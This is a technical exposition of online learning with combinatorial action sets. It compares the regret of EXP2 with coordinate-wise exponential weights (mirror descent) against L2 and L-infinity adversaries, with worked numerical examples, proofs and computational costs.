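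Dani and colleagues used the same idea on a full cube, and their proof shows how to choose ε. It takes about 1/ε² observations to distinguish two coins whose biases differ by ε. A given pair comes up only about 2n/d times in n rounds, so the forecaster stays uncertain about it for most of the game if ε is around √(d/n). A wrong choice in one pair adds ε/d to the regret per round on average. With d/2 pairs and n rounds, the regret is of order εn, or √(dn). A larger ε would increase the regret from each mistake but let the forecaster find the better coordinate sooner, while a smaller ε would make each mistake add too little regret to matter.

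With full information, the adversary can give each stage its own block of 2n/d rounds, as in the earlier comparison of easy and hard networks, instead of picking the active coordinate at random. Cover's value then gives a lower bound of about 0.28√(dn) when n is much larger than d. The upper bound for EXP2, with Hoeffding's constant, is 0.59√(dn) for every S. So against L2 adversaries, EXP2's worst-case guarantee for the hardest set is within a factor of about 2.1 of the best possible.

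### How the bounds grow with the adversary's power

Against L-infinity adversaries, the regret bound for EXP2 is of order d^(3/2)√n, a factor of √d above the lower bound of order d√n. Coordinate-wise exponential weights attains order d√n, so the lower bound is tight up to a constant factor.

Audibert and colleagues compare three classes of adversary, each contained in the next: L2 adversaries, L-infinity adversaries, and adversaries that may choose any L2 loss vector multiplied by d. Regret scales with the losses, so the values for the largest class are d times those for the smallest.

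| Loss vectors allowed | Minimax regret, hardest set | Bound for EXP2 |
|---|---|---|
| L2 | √(dn) | √(dn) |
| L-infinity | d√n | d^(3/2)√n |
| d times an L2 vector | d^(3/2)√n | d^(3/2)√n |

The minimax regret grows by a factor of √d with each step to a larger class of losses. The bound for EXP2 grows by a factor of d at the first step and does not change at the second, because its proof uses only the range of an action's loss, and an action can lose up to d in both of the larger classes.

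But the two classes are very different. On the 20-stage chain, where d is 40, the largest class includes a loss vector with a delay of 40 on a single link. An L-infinity adversary can delay each link by at most 1, so it can give a route a loss of 20 only by delaying all 20 of its links. Any better bound for EXP2 has to use this restriction.

Such a bound exists for the chain. The weight of a route is a product over stages, so EXP2 chooses its link at each stage independently, as if it ran a separate two-expert forecaster there. Its regret is the sum of 20 two-expert regrets. When η suits a two-expert game, each is at most 59 in 10,000 rounds, so the total is at most about 1,180. This is far below the bound of 5,270 that follows from the range, and the minimax regret for this set is about 800. EXP2 therefore does well on the chain, even though this is the set used to prove the lower bound.

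The loss at each stage has a variance of at most 1/4, and the choices at different stages are independent, so the variance of the total loss is at most m/4. A quantity that ranges from 0 to m could have a variance of m²/4. The range-based bound allows for this larger variance, which makes it looser by a factor of √m, here about 4.5. A forecaster tuned to that bound would also use a learning rate η that is √m times too small for the chain, and the sum over stages would then guarantee only a regret of at most about 2,760.

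Putta and Shetty (2018), in *Exponential Weights on the Hypercube in Polynomial Time*, proved the corresponding result for the full cube, where S contains all 2ᵈ vectors and each coordinate of the loss lies between −1 and 1. With non-negative losses, the game would be trivial because the all-zero vector would always have zero loss. On the cube, EXP2 sets each coordinate to 1 independently, with probability 1/(1 + exp(η L(i))). A direct analysis of EXP2 gives a regret bound of 2d^(3/2)√(n ln 2). An analysis that uses this independence lowers the bound to 2d√(n ln 2), again with a learning rate √d times higher. Putta and Shetty also show that no forecaster can improve on the order d√n.

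The variance can be as large as m²/4 on other sets. Koolen and colleagues obtain their lower bounds from d/m actions that share no coordinates. The adversary gives all m coordinates of an action the same loss, so the game becomes one with d/m experts whose losses range from 0 to m. This forces regret of order m√(n log(d/m)), the same order as in m parallel games. If S contains only these d/m actions, the bound for EXP2 also has this order, because ln |S| = ln(d/m).

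EXP2's general bound multiplies the worst value of ln |S| by the worst variance, but neither example has both. The chain has very many actions and a small variance, while the disjoint set has few actions and a large variance. EXP2's regret is of the optimal order in both cases.

### The question of Koolen, Warmuth and Kivinen

In 2010 nobody knew whether EXP2's regret reached its upper bound on any action set. Koolen and colleagues had shown that coordinate-wise exponential weights avoids the extra factor of √m in EXP2's bound on m-sets, permutations, spanning trees and some other action sets, and that its regret on these sets is optimal up to a constant. They could not say whether EXP2's extra factor was "real or simply an artifact of the bounding technique". They knew of no set on which EXP2 was clearly suboptimal, and their main open problem was whether one exists.

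There is a partial result in favour of EXP2, based on the "unit rule". The adversary can split a loss vector into several rounds, each with a loss on only one coordinate, without changing the total loss of any fixed action. If such a split never reduces EXP2's loss, the worst case has a loss on only one coordinate in each round, so no action can lose more than 1 in a round.

The rule holds for m-sets. Suppose the forecaster chooses two of three items, all pairs start with equal weight, and η = ln 2. If items 1 and 2 both lose 1 in the same round, the expected loss is 2/3 + 2/3 = 4/3. If item 1 loses 1 in the first round and item 2 loses 1 in the second, EXP2 shifts weight away from the pairs that contain item 1 after the first round, and the probability of choosing item 2 rises from 2/3 to 3/4. The expected loss over the two rounds is then 2/3 + 3/4 = 17/12, which is more than 4/3. Koolen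 and colleagues prove that, for all m-sets, a loss on one item never lowers the probability of choosing another.

Splitting can turn n rounds into as many as dn but leaves the best action's total loss L* unchanged, so we use a bound that depends on L* rather than on the number of rounds. With losses now between 0 and 1, the regret is at most √(2L* ln |S|) + ln |S|. Since L* is at most mn and ln |S| is of order m log(d/m), the first term is at most of order m√(n log(d/m)). EXP2 therefore has regret of the optimal order on m-sets against L-infinity adversaries once n is large enough for the first term to dominate.

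The rule fails in the small network. Link AC lies only on the upper route, which also uses PA. If PA and AC both have a delay of 1 in the first round, the expected loss is 2/3 + 1/3 = 1. If the delay on PA comes first, the probability of using AC falls from 1/3 to 1/4, and the total is 11/12. The opposite order gives 14/15. When links tend to be used together, delays on them hurt EXP2 more if they arrive in the same round. Koolen and colleagues also found counterexamples for permutations and directed spanning trees, but the rule holds for undirected spanning trees.

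EXP2 may still do well on a set that breaks the rule, because the rule is only one way to prove a better bound. The small network has just three routes, too few for the extra factor to matter. Showing that EXP2 cannot avoid the extra factor requires a set with exponentially many actions and losses that EXP2 cannot average out. Audibert and colleagues constructed such an example in 2011, in which EXP2's regret is of order d^(3/2)√n for every learning rate.

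## Why one learning rate fails against L-infinity adversaries

EXP2's general bound against L-infinity adversaries allows for a very large number of actions and a very large variance at once, but neither the chain nor the set of disjoint actions has both. Audibert and colleagues construct a set that does, using half of the coordinates for each property. They prove that on this set, for every n ≥ d and every learning rate η, some L-infinity adversary makes EXP2's regret at least a constant times d^(3/2)√n. EXP2 therefore does incur the extra factor in its bound, which answers the question Koolen and colleagues asked.

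### The action set

Let d be a multiple of 4. In each round the forecaster picks any subset of d/4 coordinates from the first d/2. The other d/2 coordinates form two blocks of d/4 each, and the forecaster also picks one whole block. Every action therefore has m = d/2 ones.

With d = 16, the forecaster picks four of the coordinates 1 to 8 and then either all of coordinates 9 to 12 or all of coordinates 13 to 16. There are 70 options for the first choice and two for the second, so S has 140 actions. For large d, the logarithm of the number of actions is close to (d/2) ln 2.

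As with the stages of the chain, EXP2 draws the subset and the block independently, each by exponential weights with the same η. Its regret is the sum of the regrets from the two choices.

### Alternating losses punish a high learning rate

Suppose the adversary sets every loss in the first half of the coordinates to zero and splits the second half into two equal blocks. It puts a loss of 1 on every coordinate of the first block in odd rounds, and on every coordinate of the second block in even rounds. This is the same alternation that hurts exponential weights in the two-expert game, except that the losing option now loses d/4 instead of 1.

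Before each odd round the blocks have equal totals, so EXP2 picks each with probability 1/2 and has an expected loss of d/8. Before each even round the first block is behind by d/4. EXP2 then picks the second block, which is about to lose, with probability 1/(1 + exp(−ηd/4)). If n is even, its expected total loss is

nd/16 + (nd/8) / (1 + exp(−ηd/4)).

Both blocks lose nd/8 over the whole game. Subtracting this gives

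regret = (nd/16) · tanh(ηd/8),

where tanh(x) = (eˣ − e⁻ˣ)/(eˣ + e⁻ˣ) is close to x when x is small and levels off at 1 when x is large.

For small η the regret is about ηnd²/128. The basic bound for N experts contains the term ηn/8 when losses range from 0 to 1, and multiplying this term by the square of the new range, (d/4)², gives the same value. The alternating losses therefore cause EXP2 to incur the full rescaled term for the block choice. For large η, EXP2 picks the losing block in nearly every even round, and its regret approaches nd/16.

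### Steady losses punish a low learning rate

The other adversary uses the same loss vector in every round. It sets the losses on both blocks to zero, so the choice of block does not matter. Among the first d/2 coordinates, d/4 have loss 1 − ε and d/4 have loss 1. The best subset consists of all the coordinates with loss 1 − ε, and each coordinate with loss 1 that EXP2 picks adds ε to its regret.

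Let k = d/4. A subset with i low-loss coordinates has k − i high-loss ones, and there are C(k,i)² such subsets, where C(k,i) is the number of ways to choose i items from k. After t rounds, each low-loss coordinate in a subset multiplies the subset's weight by exp(ηεt) relative to a high-loss one. On average, half of the coordinates that EXP2 picks at the start are high-loss. This share falls over time, so the total regret over n rounds is at least n times the regret in the last round.

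Audibert and colleagues set ε = min(ln 2/(ηn), 1), so the factor exp(ηεt) never exceeds 2. They prove that at least a third of EXP2's picks then have the higher loss, on average. The derivative of this share with respect to the factor is a negative multiple of a variance, so the share is smallest when the factor is 2. That minimum is 1/3 for k = 1 and 0.40 for k = 4, and it approaches √2 − 1, about 0.41, as k grows. They check values of k up to a million numerically and use Stirling's formula for larger ones.

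With at least a third of d/4 picks dear in every round, the regret is at least

n · ε · d/12 = min( d ln 2/(12η), nd/12 ).

### No value of η avoids both

If η is at least 8/d, the alternating losses force a regret of at least (nd/16) tanh(1), about 0.048nd. If η is below 8/d, we can use the fact that tanh(x) ≥ x · tanh(1) for x between 0 and 1. The alternating losses then force at least tanh(1) · ηnd²/128, which rises with η, while the steady losses force at least d ln 2/(12η), which falls with η. The larger of two positive numbers is at least the square root of their product, and η cancels in the product:

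√( tanh(1) · ηnd²/128 · d ln 2/(12η) ) ≈ 0.0185 d^(3/2)√n.

In the remaining cases the regret is at least 0.048nd or nd/12. Both exceed 0.0185 d^(3/2)√n, because nd is at least d^(3/2)√n whenever n ≥ d.

The 2013 paper by Audibert and colleagues states the result with the constant 0.01. The 2011 paper has 0.02, but its derivation divides by tanh(1) where it should multiply. The theorem still holds with 0.02, because a sharper calculation for the same set, given below, gives a larger constant.

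### One η for two different tasks

EXP2 would do well on this set if it could use a separate learning rate for each choice. The block choice is a two-expert game with losses up to d/4. Its ideal η is about 9.4/(d√n), which guarantees regret of at most 0.15 d√n. The subset choice is an m-set problem, and the unit rule shows that EXP2 has regret of the optimal order on m-sets. In long games the bound is about 0.42 d√n, with η around 1.7/√n. The subset choice therefore needs a learning rate about 0.18d times as large as the block choice does, or about 180 times as large when d = 1,000.

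The block choice and the subset choice differ in both the start-up term and the per-round term of the regret. With only two blocks, the start-up term for the block choice is just (ln 2)/η. But when a block loses, all d/4 of its coordinates lose together, so its weight falls by a factor of exp(−ηd/4). The forecaster therefore reacts about d/4 times as strongly as it would to a single coordinate, and each misplaced reaction adds d/4 times as much regret. This makes the per-round term of order ηd². For the subset choice, the start-up term is of order d/η because there are so many subsets, while the per-round term is only of order ηd.

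The table shows the order of the worst-case regret from each choice at three learning rates, for games with n at least d².

| Learning rate η | Regret from the subset | Regret from the block |
|---|---|---|
| 1/√n | d√n | d²√n |
| 1/√(dn) | d^(3/2)√n | d^(3/2)√n |
| 1/(d√n) | d²√n | d√n |

The best single η has the order shown in the middle row, where the regret for each choice is √d times what it would be at that choice's own best rate.

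A product structure is harmless when all its parts need similar learning rates. On the chain, every stage has two links with losses between 0 and 1, so an η that suits one stage suits them all. Fan and colleagues find that EXP2 is also optimal, up to a constant, on products of expert problems with different numbers of experts, provided that every action's total loss stays between −1 and 1. Under the same limit, they prove that EXP2 is suboptimal on some m-sets, though only by a factor of √(log d). The proof again uses steady losses against a low η and alternating losses against a high one.

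The unit rule fails on this set for the same reason as on the small network: the coordinates of a block are used together.

### Sixteen coordinates and 10,000 rounds

For d = 16 and n = 10,000, the learning rate that minimises EXP2's general regret bound is √(2 ln 2/(dn)), about 0.0029. At that rate, the bound is 7,535. Coordinate-wise exponential weights guarantees regret of at most d√(2n), which is 2,263.

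At this η, the alternating losses force a regret of 59. For the steady losses, ε is about 0.024, and the proof shows that the regret is at least 314. The theorem with the constant 0.01 gives a lower bound of only 64 because it has to hold for every η.

The steady losses can do far more damage than the proof requires. The proof treats every round as if it were the last, when EXP2 has learned the most, so it needs an ε small enough that EXP2 still makes many mistakes at the end. We can instead set ε = 1, which gives the cheap coordinates a loss of 0, and add up the regret of all the rounds. Define

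W(s) = Σᵢ C(k,i)² exp(−s(k − i)),

which is the total weight of all subsets after t rounds if s = ηt. The expected number of dear coordinates that EXP2 picks is the rate at which ln W falls as s grows. This number decreases over time, so its sum over the rounds is at least the corresponding integral:

regret ≥ (ln W(0) − ln W(ηn))/η.

W(0) is the number of subsets. W(ηn) is close to 1 once EXP2 has found the best subset, because only that subset keeps its weight. The regret is therefore nearly (ln W(0))/η. In the example this is (ln 70)/0.0029, or about 1,443.

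The adversary can also impose both kinds of losses in the same rounds, because an L-infinity limit applies to each coordinate separately. It can put steady losses on the first half of the coordinates and alternating losses on the blocks, and the two regrets add up.

| Learning rate η | Steady losses (ε = 1) | Alternating losses | Total regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 4,249 | 20 | 4,269 |
| 0.0029 | 1,444 | 59 | 1,503 |
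| 0.0146 | 292 | 292 | 584 |
| 0.05 | 86 | 997 | 1,083 |
| 0.1 | 43 | 1,974 | 2,017 |

All of these figures come from one loss sequence, so this adversary does not need to know η. The best rate against it, 0.0146, is about five times the rate from the general bound. That bound allows for 2¹⁶ actions with losses up to 16, but this set has 140 actions with losses up to 8. With the correct range and number of actions, the basic analysis gives an upper bound of 1,914 at η = 0.0029, so EXP2's worst-case regret at that rate is between 1,503 and 1,914. This is less than the 2,263 that coordinate-wise exponential weights guarantees for every set with 16 coordinates, so the example gives no reason to prefer that method when d is this small.

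### How large d has to be

A lower bound of c·d^(3/2)√n exceeds d√(2n) only if d is larger than 2/c². With the constant 0.02 from the 2011 paper, d must be above 5,000. The corrected constant of 0.0185 raises the threshold to about 5,800, and the 0.01 in the 2013 paper raises it to 20,000. Taken at face value, these thresholds would make the result relevant only to very large problems.

Most of this comes from the way the proof estimates the regret. In long games, the combined losses from the example force a regret of about

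(d ln 2)/(2η) + ηnd²/128,

which is at least (√(ln 2)/8) d^(3/2)√n, or 0.104 d^(3/2)√n, for every η. With the exact number of subsets in place of the approximation, EXP2's regret exceeds d√(2n) from d = 192 onwards. For d = 1,000 it is at least 2.3 times as large, and for d = 10,000 at least 7.4 times.

The basic analysis gives an upper bound of 0.208 d^(3/2)√n on EXP2's regret for this set, where losses are at most d/2 and the logarithm of the number of actions is about (d/2) ln 2. The combined losses force half that much regret, so the bound overstates EXP2's worst case here by at most a factor of 2.

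### Variations on the forecaster and the set

The theorem assumes a fixed η, but the argument extends to any schedule of learning rates that the forecaster fixes in advance. The proof compares each round's rate with a threshold of order 1/√(dn). If at least half of the rounds have a rate above the threshold, the adversary uses alternating losses, starting in round 1 or round 2, whichever puts one block ahead in more of the high-rate rounds. At least a quarter of all rounds then contribute to the regret. Otherwise, the adversary uses steady losses with ε set for the threshold, and each low-rate round contributes. The regret is still of order d^(3/2)√n, with about half the constant. This argument does not cover schedules that react to the losses.

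EXP2 also starts with equal weights on all actions. Unequal weights would not lower the regret from learning which subset is best, because some subset would start with no more than its equal share, and the adversary could give that subset the lowest loss.

Every action in the set has d/2 ones, but a similar set works when each action has a smaller number m of ones. Let m be even and at most d/2. The forecaster chooses m/2 of the first d − m coordinates, together with one of two blocks that each contain half of the remaining m. In long games, the same combination of losses forces EXP2's regret to be at least ¼ m^(3/2)√(n ln(d/m)), so its upper bound in terms of m and d is also of the right order.

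This analysis assumes full information. Under semi-bandit feedback, EXP2 uses estimated losses, so the probabilities in these calculations no longer apply directly.

### The full hypercube

EXP2 doesn't have this problem on the full hypercube. Putta and Shetty showed that its regret there is of the optimal order. The choice for every coordinate is the same, to include it or leave it out, so all d choices need the same learning rate, of order 1/√n.

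Suppose the adversary uses alternating losses on the cube, with a loss of 1 on every coordinate in odd rounds and −1 in even rounds. Each pair of rounds then adds about η/4 to the regret for each coordinate, or ηd/4 in total, compared with ηd²/64 on the set with blocks. The total for the cube grows only linearly in d because EXP2 updates each coordinate separately, even when the adversary gives them all the same loss.

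Putta and Shetty attribute the extra factor of √d in the direct, action-by-action analysis of the cube to the inequality exp(−x) ≤ 1 − x + x², which they use for x ≥ −1. In the direct analysis, x is η times an action's loss, so η can be at most 1/d. In the coordinate-wise analysis, x is η times the loss on one coordinate, so η can be as large as 1.

This restriction matters only in short games, because once n exceeds about 0.7d², the higher learning rate, √(ln 2/n), is below 1/d and both analyses permit it. In longer games, the analyses still differ in the x² term. An action's loss can be as large as d, so its square can add ηd² to the bound in every round, whereas the squares of d separate coordinate losses together add at most ηd.

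The constants for two experts also carry over to the cube. In long games, EXP2 can guarantee a regret of about 0.59 d√n, and the minimax regret is about 0.40 d√n, which is d times Cover's value. The adversary can force the minimax regret by tossing a fair coin in every round to set each coordinate's loss to 1 or −1, with a separate toss for each coordinate. EXP2 therefore stays within a factor of 1.48 of the minimax regret, however large d is.

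## Weighting coordinates instead of whole actions: the forecasters that close the gap

EXP2 multiplies an action's weight by exp(−η × its loss), so the weight falls sharply when many of the action's coordinates lose together. Coordinate-wise exponential weights, or LINEXP, keeps one number wᵢ for each coordinate i, which is the probability that the next action uses that coordinate. These d probabilities determine the expected loss w·ℓ, however the forecaster spreads its probability over the actions.

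The possible vectors of d probabilities are exactly the points of the convex hull of S. On the small network, for example, a packet that enters A must also leave it, so the probability of PA must equal the sum of the probabilities of AC and AD. An exponential update of the coordinates usually moves w out of the hull. The forecaster must then bring it back, and mirror descent supplies a rule for doing so.

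### A gradient step and a projection

Nemirovski and Yudin developed mirror descent for convex optimisation in the late 1970s. It requires a strictly convex function F, which defines a kind of distance between two vectors, the Bregman divergence:

D(u, v) = F(u) − F(v) − (u − v)·∇F(v).

D(u, v) is the gap at u between F and its tangent plane at v. It is zero when u = v and positive otherwise, but in general D(u, v) differs from D(v, u).

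In each round the forecaster

1. draws an action from some distribution over S whose mean is w, and sees ℓ;
2. computes w′ from ∇F(w′) = ∇F(w) − ηℓ;
3. moves to the point of the convex hull with the smallest divergence from w′, which becomes the next w.

If F is half the sum of squares, step 2 is ordinary gradient descent, w′ = w − ηℓ. LINEXP uses the negative entropy, F(w) = Σᵢ (wᵢ ln wᵢ − wᵢ). The i-th coordinate of its gradient is ln wᵢ, so step 2 becomes w′ᵢ = wᵢ exp(−ηℓᵢ). The divergence is the relative entropy,

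D(u, v) = Σᵢ (uᵢ ln(uᵢ/vᵢ) − uᵢ + vᵢ).

Audibert and colleagues point out that EXP2 is mirror descent with the same function, but with |S| coordinates, one for each action. The hull is then the set of all probability distributions over S, and projecting onto it just divides the weights by their sum. The two methods are therefore identical with N experts. They also coincide on the chain, where the hull only requires the probabilities of the two links at each stage to add up to one.

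### Choosing two of four items

For m-sets, the hull contains every vector whose coordinates lie between 0 and 1 and add up to m. *Randomized Online PCA Algorithms with Regret Bounds* (Warmuth and Kuzmin, 2008) gives simple procedures for both the projection and the draw.

Let m = 2, d = 4 and η = ln 2, and suppose that after some rounds w = (0.8, 0.6, 0.4, 0.2). To draw a pair, the forecaster first gives {1, 2} as much probability as it can, which is 0.6. This leaves weights of (0.2, 0, 0.4, 0.2) and a probability of 0.4 to distribute. Item 3 still has weight 0.4, so it must be in every remaining pair, and {1, 3} and {3, 4} get 0.2 each. In general, this greedy procedure uses at most d sets and takes time of order d². Other distributions with the same mean, such as 0.4 on {1, 2}, 0.4 on {1, 3} and 0.2 on {2, 4}, would work equally well.

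Now items 2, 3 and 4 each incur a loss of 1. The update halves their weights, which gives (0.8, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1). Rescaling these to a total of 2 would raise item 1 to 1.14, which is not a probability. The projection therefore sets item 1 to 1 and rescales the others to sum to 1. The result is (1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/6), so the forecaster is certain to choose item 1 next, together with one other item.

EXP2 would choose item 1 with probability only 0.81 after the same losses, provided LINEXP had not capped any item earlier. In a similar example with three items, Warmuth and Kuzmin find probability 1 for LINEXP and 6/7 for EXP2.

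The cap also erases part of item 1's lead. If only item 1 incurs a loss of 1 in the next round, all four items have the same total loss over the two rounds. EXP2 then returns to its earlier probabilities, but LINEXP moves to about (0.67, 0.67, 0.44, 0.22). A related rule, follow the regularised leader, minimises η times the total past loss plus F over the hull, and it would return to (0.8, 0.6, 0.4, 0.2). For m-sets, this rule is equivalent to mirror descent only until a cap takes effect, though Audibert and colleagues present the two as equivalent.

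### The proof of the two bounds

Fix an action u and consider one round. The definition of the divergence gives

η ℓ·(w − u) = D(u, w) − D(u, w′) + D(w, w′).

Projecting w′ onto the hull cannot increase its divergence from u, because u lies in the hull. (This is the generalised Pythagorean theorem for Bregman divergences.) We can therefore replace D(u, w′) with the divergence of u from the next round's w. When we add up the rounds, these terms cancel in pairs and only the first one matters:

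regret ≤ D(u, w₁)/η + (1/η) Σₜ D(wₜ, w′ₜ₊₁).

For the negative entropy, D(w, w′) = Σᵢ wᵢ (exp(−ηℓᵢ) − 1 + ηℓᵢ). Since exp(−x) ≤ 1 − x + x²/2 for x ≥ 0, this is at most (η²/2) Σᵢ wᵢℓᵢ².

LINEXP starts from the projection of (1, …, 1) onto the hull. The divergence of u from (1, …, 1) is the number of zeros in u, so D(u, w₁) is at most d, and

regret ≤ d/η + (η/2) Σₜ Σᵢ wᵢ,ₜ ℓᵢ,ₜ².

Against an L-infinity adversary, the inner sum is at most d, because there are d coordinates and no weight or loss exceeds 1. With η = √(2/n), the regret is then at most d√(2n). Under the L2 limit, ℓᵢ² ≤ ℓᵢ, so the inner sum is at most the forecaster's expected loss, which is at most 1. With η = √(2d/n), the regret is then at most √(2dn).

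| | EXP2 | LINEXP |
|---|---|---|
| Start-up term | (d ln 2)/η | d/η |
| Per-round term, L-infinity | ηd²/2 | ηd/2 |
| Per-round term, L2 | η/2 | η/2 |
| Regret bound, L-infinity | √(2d³n ln 2) | d√(2n) |
| Regret bound, L2 | √(2dn ln 2) | √(2dn) |

The start-up terms are nearly the same. The factor of √d disappears against L-infinity adversaries because of the per-round term. EXP2's analysis squares an action's total loss, while LINEXP's squares the loss on each coordinate and then adds the squares, as in the coordinate-wise analysis of the hypercube.

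Against L2 adversaries both quantities are at most 1, so LINEXP has no advantage there. Its bound is even slightly larger than EXP2's.

### When a whole block loses

A small network from Koolen and colleagues shows how the projection changes the forecaster's reaction. Packets can travel from a to c directly or through b, and each route starts with probability 1/2. A delay on the link from a to b then divides that link's weight by 3. EXP2 lowers the probability of the detour to 1/4. LINEXP lowers it only to 1/3, because the link from b to c keeps its weight of 1/2 and the projection must give both links of the detour the same probability.

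The effect is much larger on the set Audibert and colleagues used to prove EXP2 suboptimal, where each action includes one of two blocks of d/4 coordinates. In the convex hull of this set, all coordinates of a block have the same probability. The projection therefore makes the ratio of the two block probabilities equal to the ratio of the geometric means of their updated weights. If every coordinate of one block has loss 1, the block's geometric mean is multiplied by exp(−η), whereas EXP2 multiplies the block's weight by exp(−ηd/4).

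For LINEXP the block choice is therefore an ordinary two-expert game with losses between 0 and 1, except that its regret is multiplied by d/4. This leaves the ideal learning rate at about 2.4/√n. The bound for the subset choice is smallest at a rate of about 1.2/√n. These two rates differ by a factor of 2 for every d, whereas EXP2's ideal rates differ by a factor proportional to d.

The alternating losses that give EXP2 a regret of (nd/16) tanh(ηd/8) give LINEXP a regret of only (nd/16) tanh(η/2). With d = 16 and n = 10,000, EXP2 has a regret of at least 584 on the combination of alternating and steady losses for every learning rate. LINEXP with η = 0.0118 has a regret of about 295 on the same sequence.

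The number of weights alone does not explain this advantage. Fan and colleagues show that on acyclic networks EXP2 is also equivalent to mirror descent on the links, but with a different convex function called the dilated entropy. In its basic form, this function replaces ln wᵢ for each link i with ln(wᵢ/p), where p is the total probability of reaching the node where the link starts.

### The sharper rate for actions with m ones

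When every action has m ones, both terms of LINEXP's bound become smaller. The weights add up to m, so the per-round term is at most ηm/2. For the start-up term, Audibert and colleagues use the fact that w₁ minimises F over the hull. This implies

D(u, w₁) ≤ F(u) − F(w₁) = Σᵢ w₁,ᵢ ln(1/w₁,ᵢ) ≤ m ln(d/m),

where the last step follows from the concavity of the logarithm. With η = √(2 ln(d/m)/n), the regret is at most

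m√(2n ln(d/m)).

For m = d/2 this is 0.59 d√n, less than half of d√(2n). In the example with d = 16 and n = 10,000, the guarantee falls from 2,263 to 942. In long games on the set with blocks, EXP2's regret exceeds this sharper LINEXP guarantee for every choice of η once d reaches 40, compared with 192 for the earlier guarantee.

Koolen and colleagues, who introduced the general method as Component Hedge, bound the regret in terms of the total loss L* of the best action. For m-sets, permutations and spanning trees, the bound is √(2L* m ln(d/m)) + m ln(d/m), which is much smaller when L* is small. When routes vary in length, the method needs different initial weights, and for a complete network with N intermediate nodes Koolen and colleagues choose weights that favour short routes. The regret against a route with k links is then at most √(4L* k ln N) + 2k ln N, where L* is now that route's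 total loss. This bound does not depend on the length of the longest route.

Their lower bound of order m√(n log(d/m)), which comes from d/m disjoint actions, holds for several of these sets individually, because a forecaster for the whole set can also play the game with d/m experts. Take m-sets with d = 12 and m = 3, and split the items into four groups of three, one for each of four experts. The adversary spreads each expert's loss evenly over the items in its group. If the m-set forecaster picks two items from group A and one from group B, an expert forecaster can follow A with probability 2/3 and B with probability 1/3 and have the same expected loss. The argument works whenever disjoint actions can cover all the coordinates. Permutations of N items qualify because the N cyclic shifts have no assignment in common. A complete graph with N nodes contains about N/2 spanning trees that share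 no edge.

For m-sets with m above d/2, tracking the items left out works better. Choosing 99 of 100 items amounts to choosing one to leave out, which is a game with 100 experts and a regret bound of 1.52√n, whereas the formula above gives 14√n. Nie, Kotłowski and Warmuth (2016), in *Online PCA with Optimal Regret*, study a more general problem in which the forecaster chooses a subspace. They track either what is chosen or what is left out, depending on the size of the subspace. They also prove lower bounds of matching order for all sizes, without letting n go to infinity as earlier proofs did.

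### What each method costs to run

LINEXP has to project onto the hull and then write w as a mixture of actions, which never takes more than d + 1 actions. Both steps are feasible if the hull can be described by a number of linear constraints that is polynomial in d. EXP2 needs no projection, only an efficient way to sum its weights.

| Actions | EXP2 | LINEXP |
|---|---|---|
| m-sets | dynamic programming | cap and rescale, then split greedily |
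| Permutations | permanent of a matrix, or random sampling | rescale rows and columns in turn, then split into matchings |
| Routes without cycles | one pass backwards through the network | rescale at the nodes until flows balance, then split into routes |
| Spanning trees | determinant | convex optimisation, then linear programming |

Permutations are the clearest case for LINEXP, because EXP2 has to compute a matrix permanent there. LINEXP projects onto the convex hull of the permutation matrices, which is the set of non-negative square matrices whose rows and columns all sum to 1. Alternately rescaling the rows and columns converges to this projection.

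For spanning trees, EXP2 is easier to compute than the forecaster that weights coordinates. Koolen and colleagues describe the hull with additional variables that represent a separate flow from the root to every other node. This takes about N³ variables for a graph with N nodes. Reformulating the projection reduces this to about N², but the coordinate-weighting forecaster still has to solve a numerical optimisation problem in every round.

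Routes in networks with cycles have no short exact description of this kind, because one would let us solve the longest-path problem efficiently, and that problem is NP-hard. Koolen and colleagues therefore project onto the larger set of flows that carry one unit from the start to the destination and may also circulate around cycles. The forecaster removes any cycles from the flow before it draws a route, which cannot increase its expected loss because delays are not negative.

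Koolen and colleagues expect EXP2 to be faster in most of their examples. Follow the perturbed leader is simpler than either method. It adds random noise to the total loss of each coordinate and plays the action with the lowest resulting total, which an ordinary shortest-path or spanning-tree algorithm can find. However, its general regret bound is larger than LINEXP's by a factor of about √d.

EXP2 thus remains attractive where its extra factor does not arise, as on m-sets in long games or against L2 adversaries.

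### Polynomial weights

The proof for LINEXP uses the entropy in only two places, the starting divergence and the per-round divergence, so other convex functions can take its place. In their 2011 paper, Audibert and colleagues propose a family called LINPOLY, with

F(w) = −(q/(q − 1)) Σᵢ wᵢ^(1 − 1/q)

for a fixed q > 1. For q = 2 this is −2 Σᵢ √wᵢ, and step 2 becomes

1/√w′ᵢ = 1/√wᵢ + ηℓᵢ.

Weights now fall polynomially with the total loss. If we ignore projections and set η = 1, a coordinate that starts with weight 1/4 and loses 1 in each of ten rounds ends at 1/144. The exponential update would reduce it to about 1/88,000.

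The same proof gives a start-up term of d/(η(q − 1)). The per-round term is ηqd/2 against L-infinity adversaries and ηq/2 against L2 adversaries. With the best learning rates, the regret is at most

- d√(2qn/(q − 1)) against L-infinity adversaries;
- √(2qdn/(q − 1)) against L2 adversaries.

For q = 2 these are 2d√n and 2√(dn), both larger than LINEXP's bounds by a factor of √2. As q grows, they approach LINEXP's bounds from above. With full information, LINPOLY therefore has the optimal order for the hardest set against both adversaries, but its guarantees are no better than LINEXP's. Its slower decay helps when the forecaster must estimate losses it did not observe.

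## Bounded action losses, one action set at a time

Against L2 adversaries, EXP2 has a regret bound of order √(n ln |S|), which is within a constant factor of the best possible for the hardest set with d coordinates. The bound is smaller for smaller sets, but |S| is a crude measure of difficulty because it ignores how the actions overlap. A set with many actions might be easy, and EXP2 might have far more regret on it than necessary.

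Fan and colleagues prove that for every S, an adversary can force regret of order √(n ln |S| / ln d) on any forecaster, so EXP2's regret is always within a factor of order √(ln d) of optimal. On some m-sets, EXP2 is worse than optimal by a factor of this order. Because Fan and colleagues allow negative losses, an action's total loss ranges from −1 to 1, and Hoeffding's lemma gives EXP2 a regret bound of √(2n ln |S|), twice the bound for losses between 0 and 1.

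### A full hypercube inside every action set

A set S shatters a group of k coordinates if all 2ᵏ patterns of zeros and ones on those coordinates occur among its actions. For example, the set of all pairs from four items shatters items 1 and 2, because a pair can contain both of them, either one without the other, or neither.

The Sauer–Shelah lemma, which Sauer and Shelah published separately in 1972, guarantees that S shatters some group of k coordinates if it has more than C(d,0) + C(d,1) + … + C(d,k−1) actions. The set in the example has six pairs, which is more than 1 + 4, so it shatters some group of two items.

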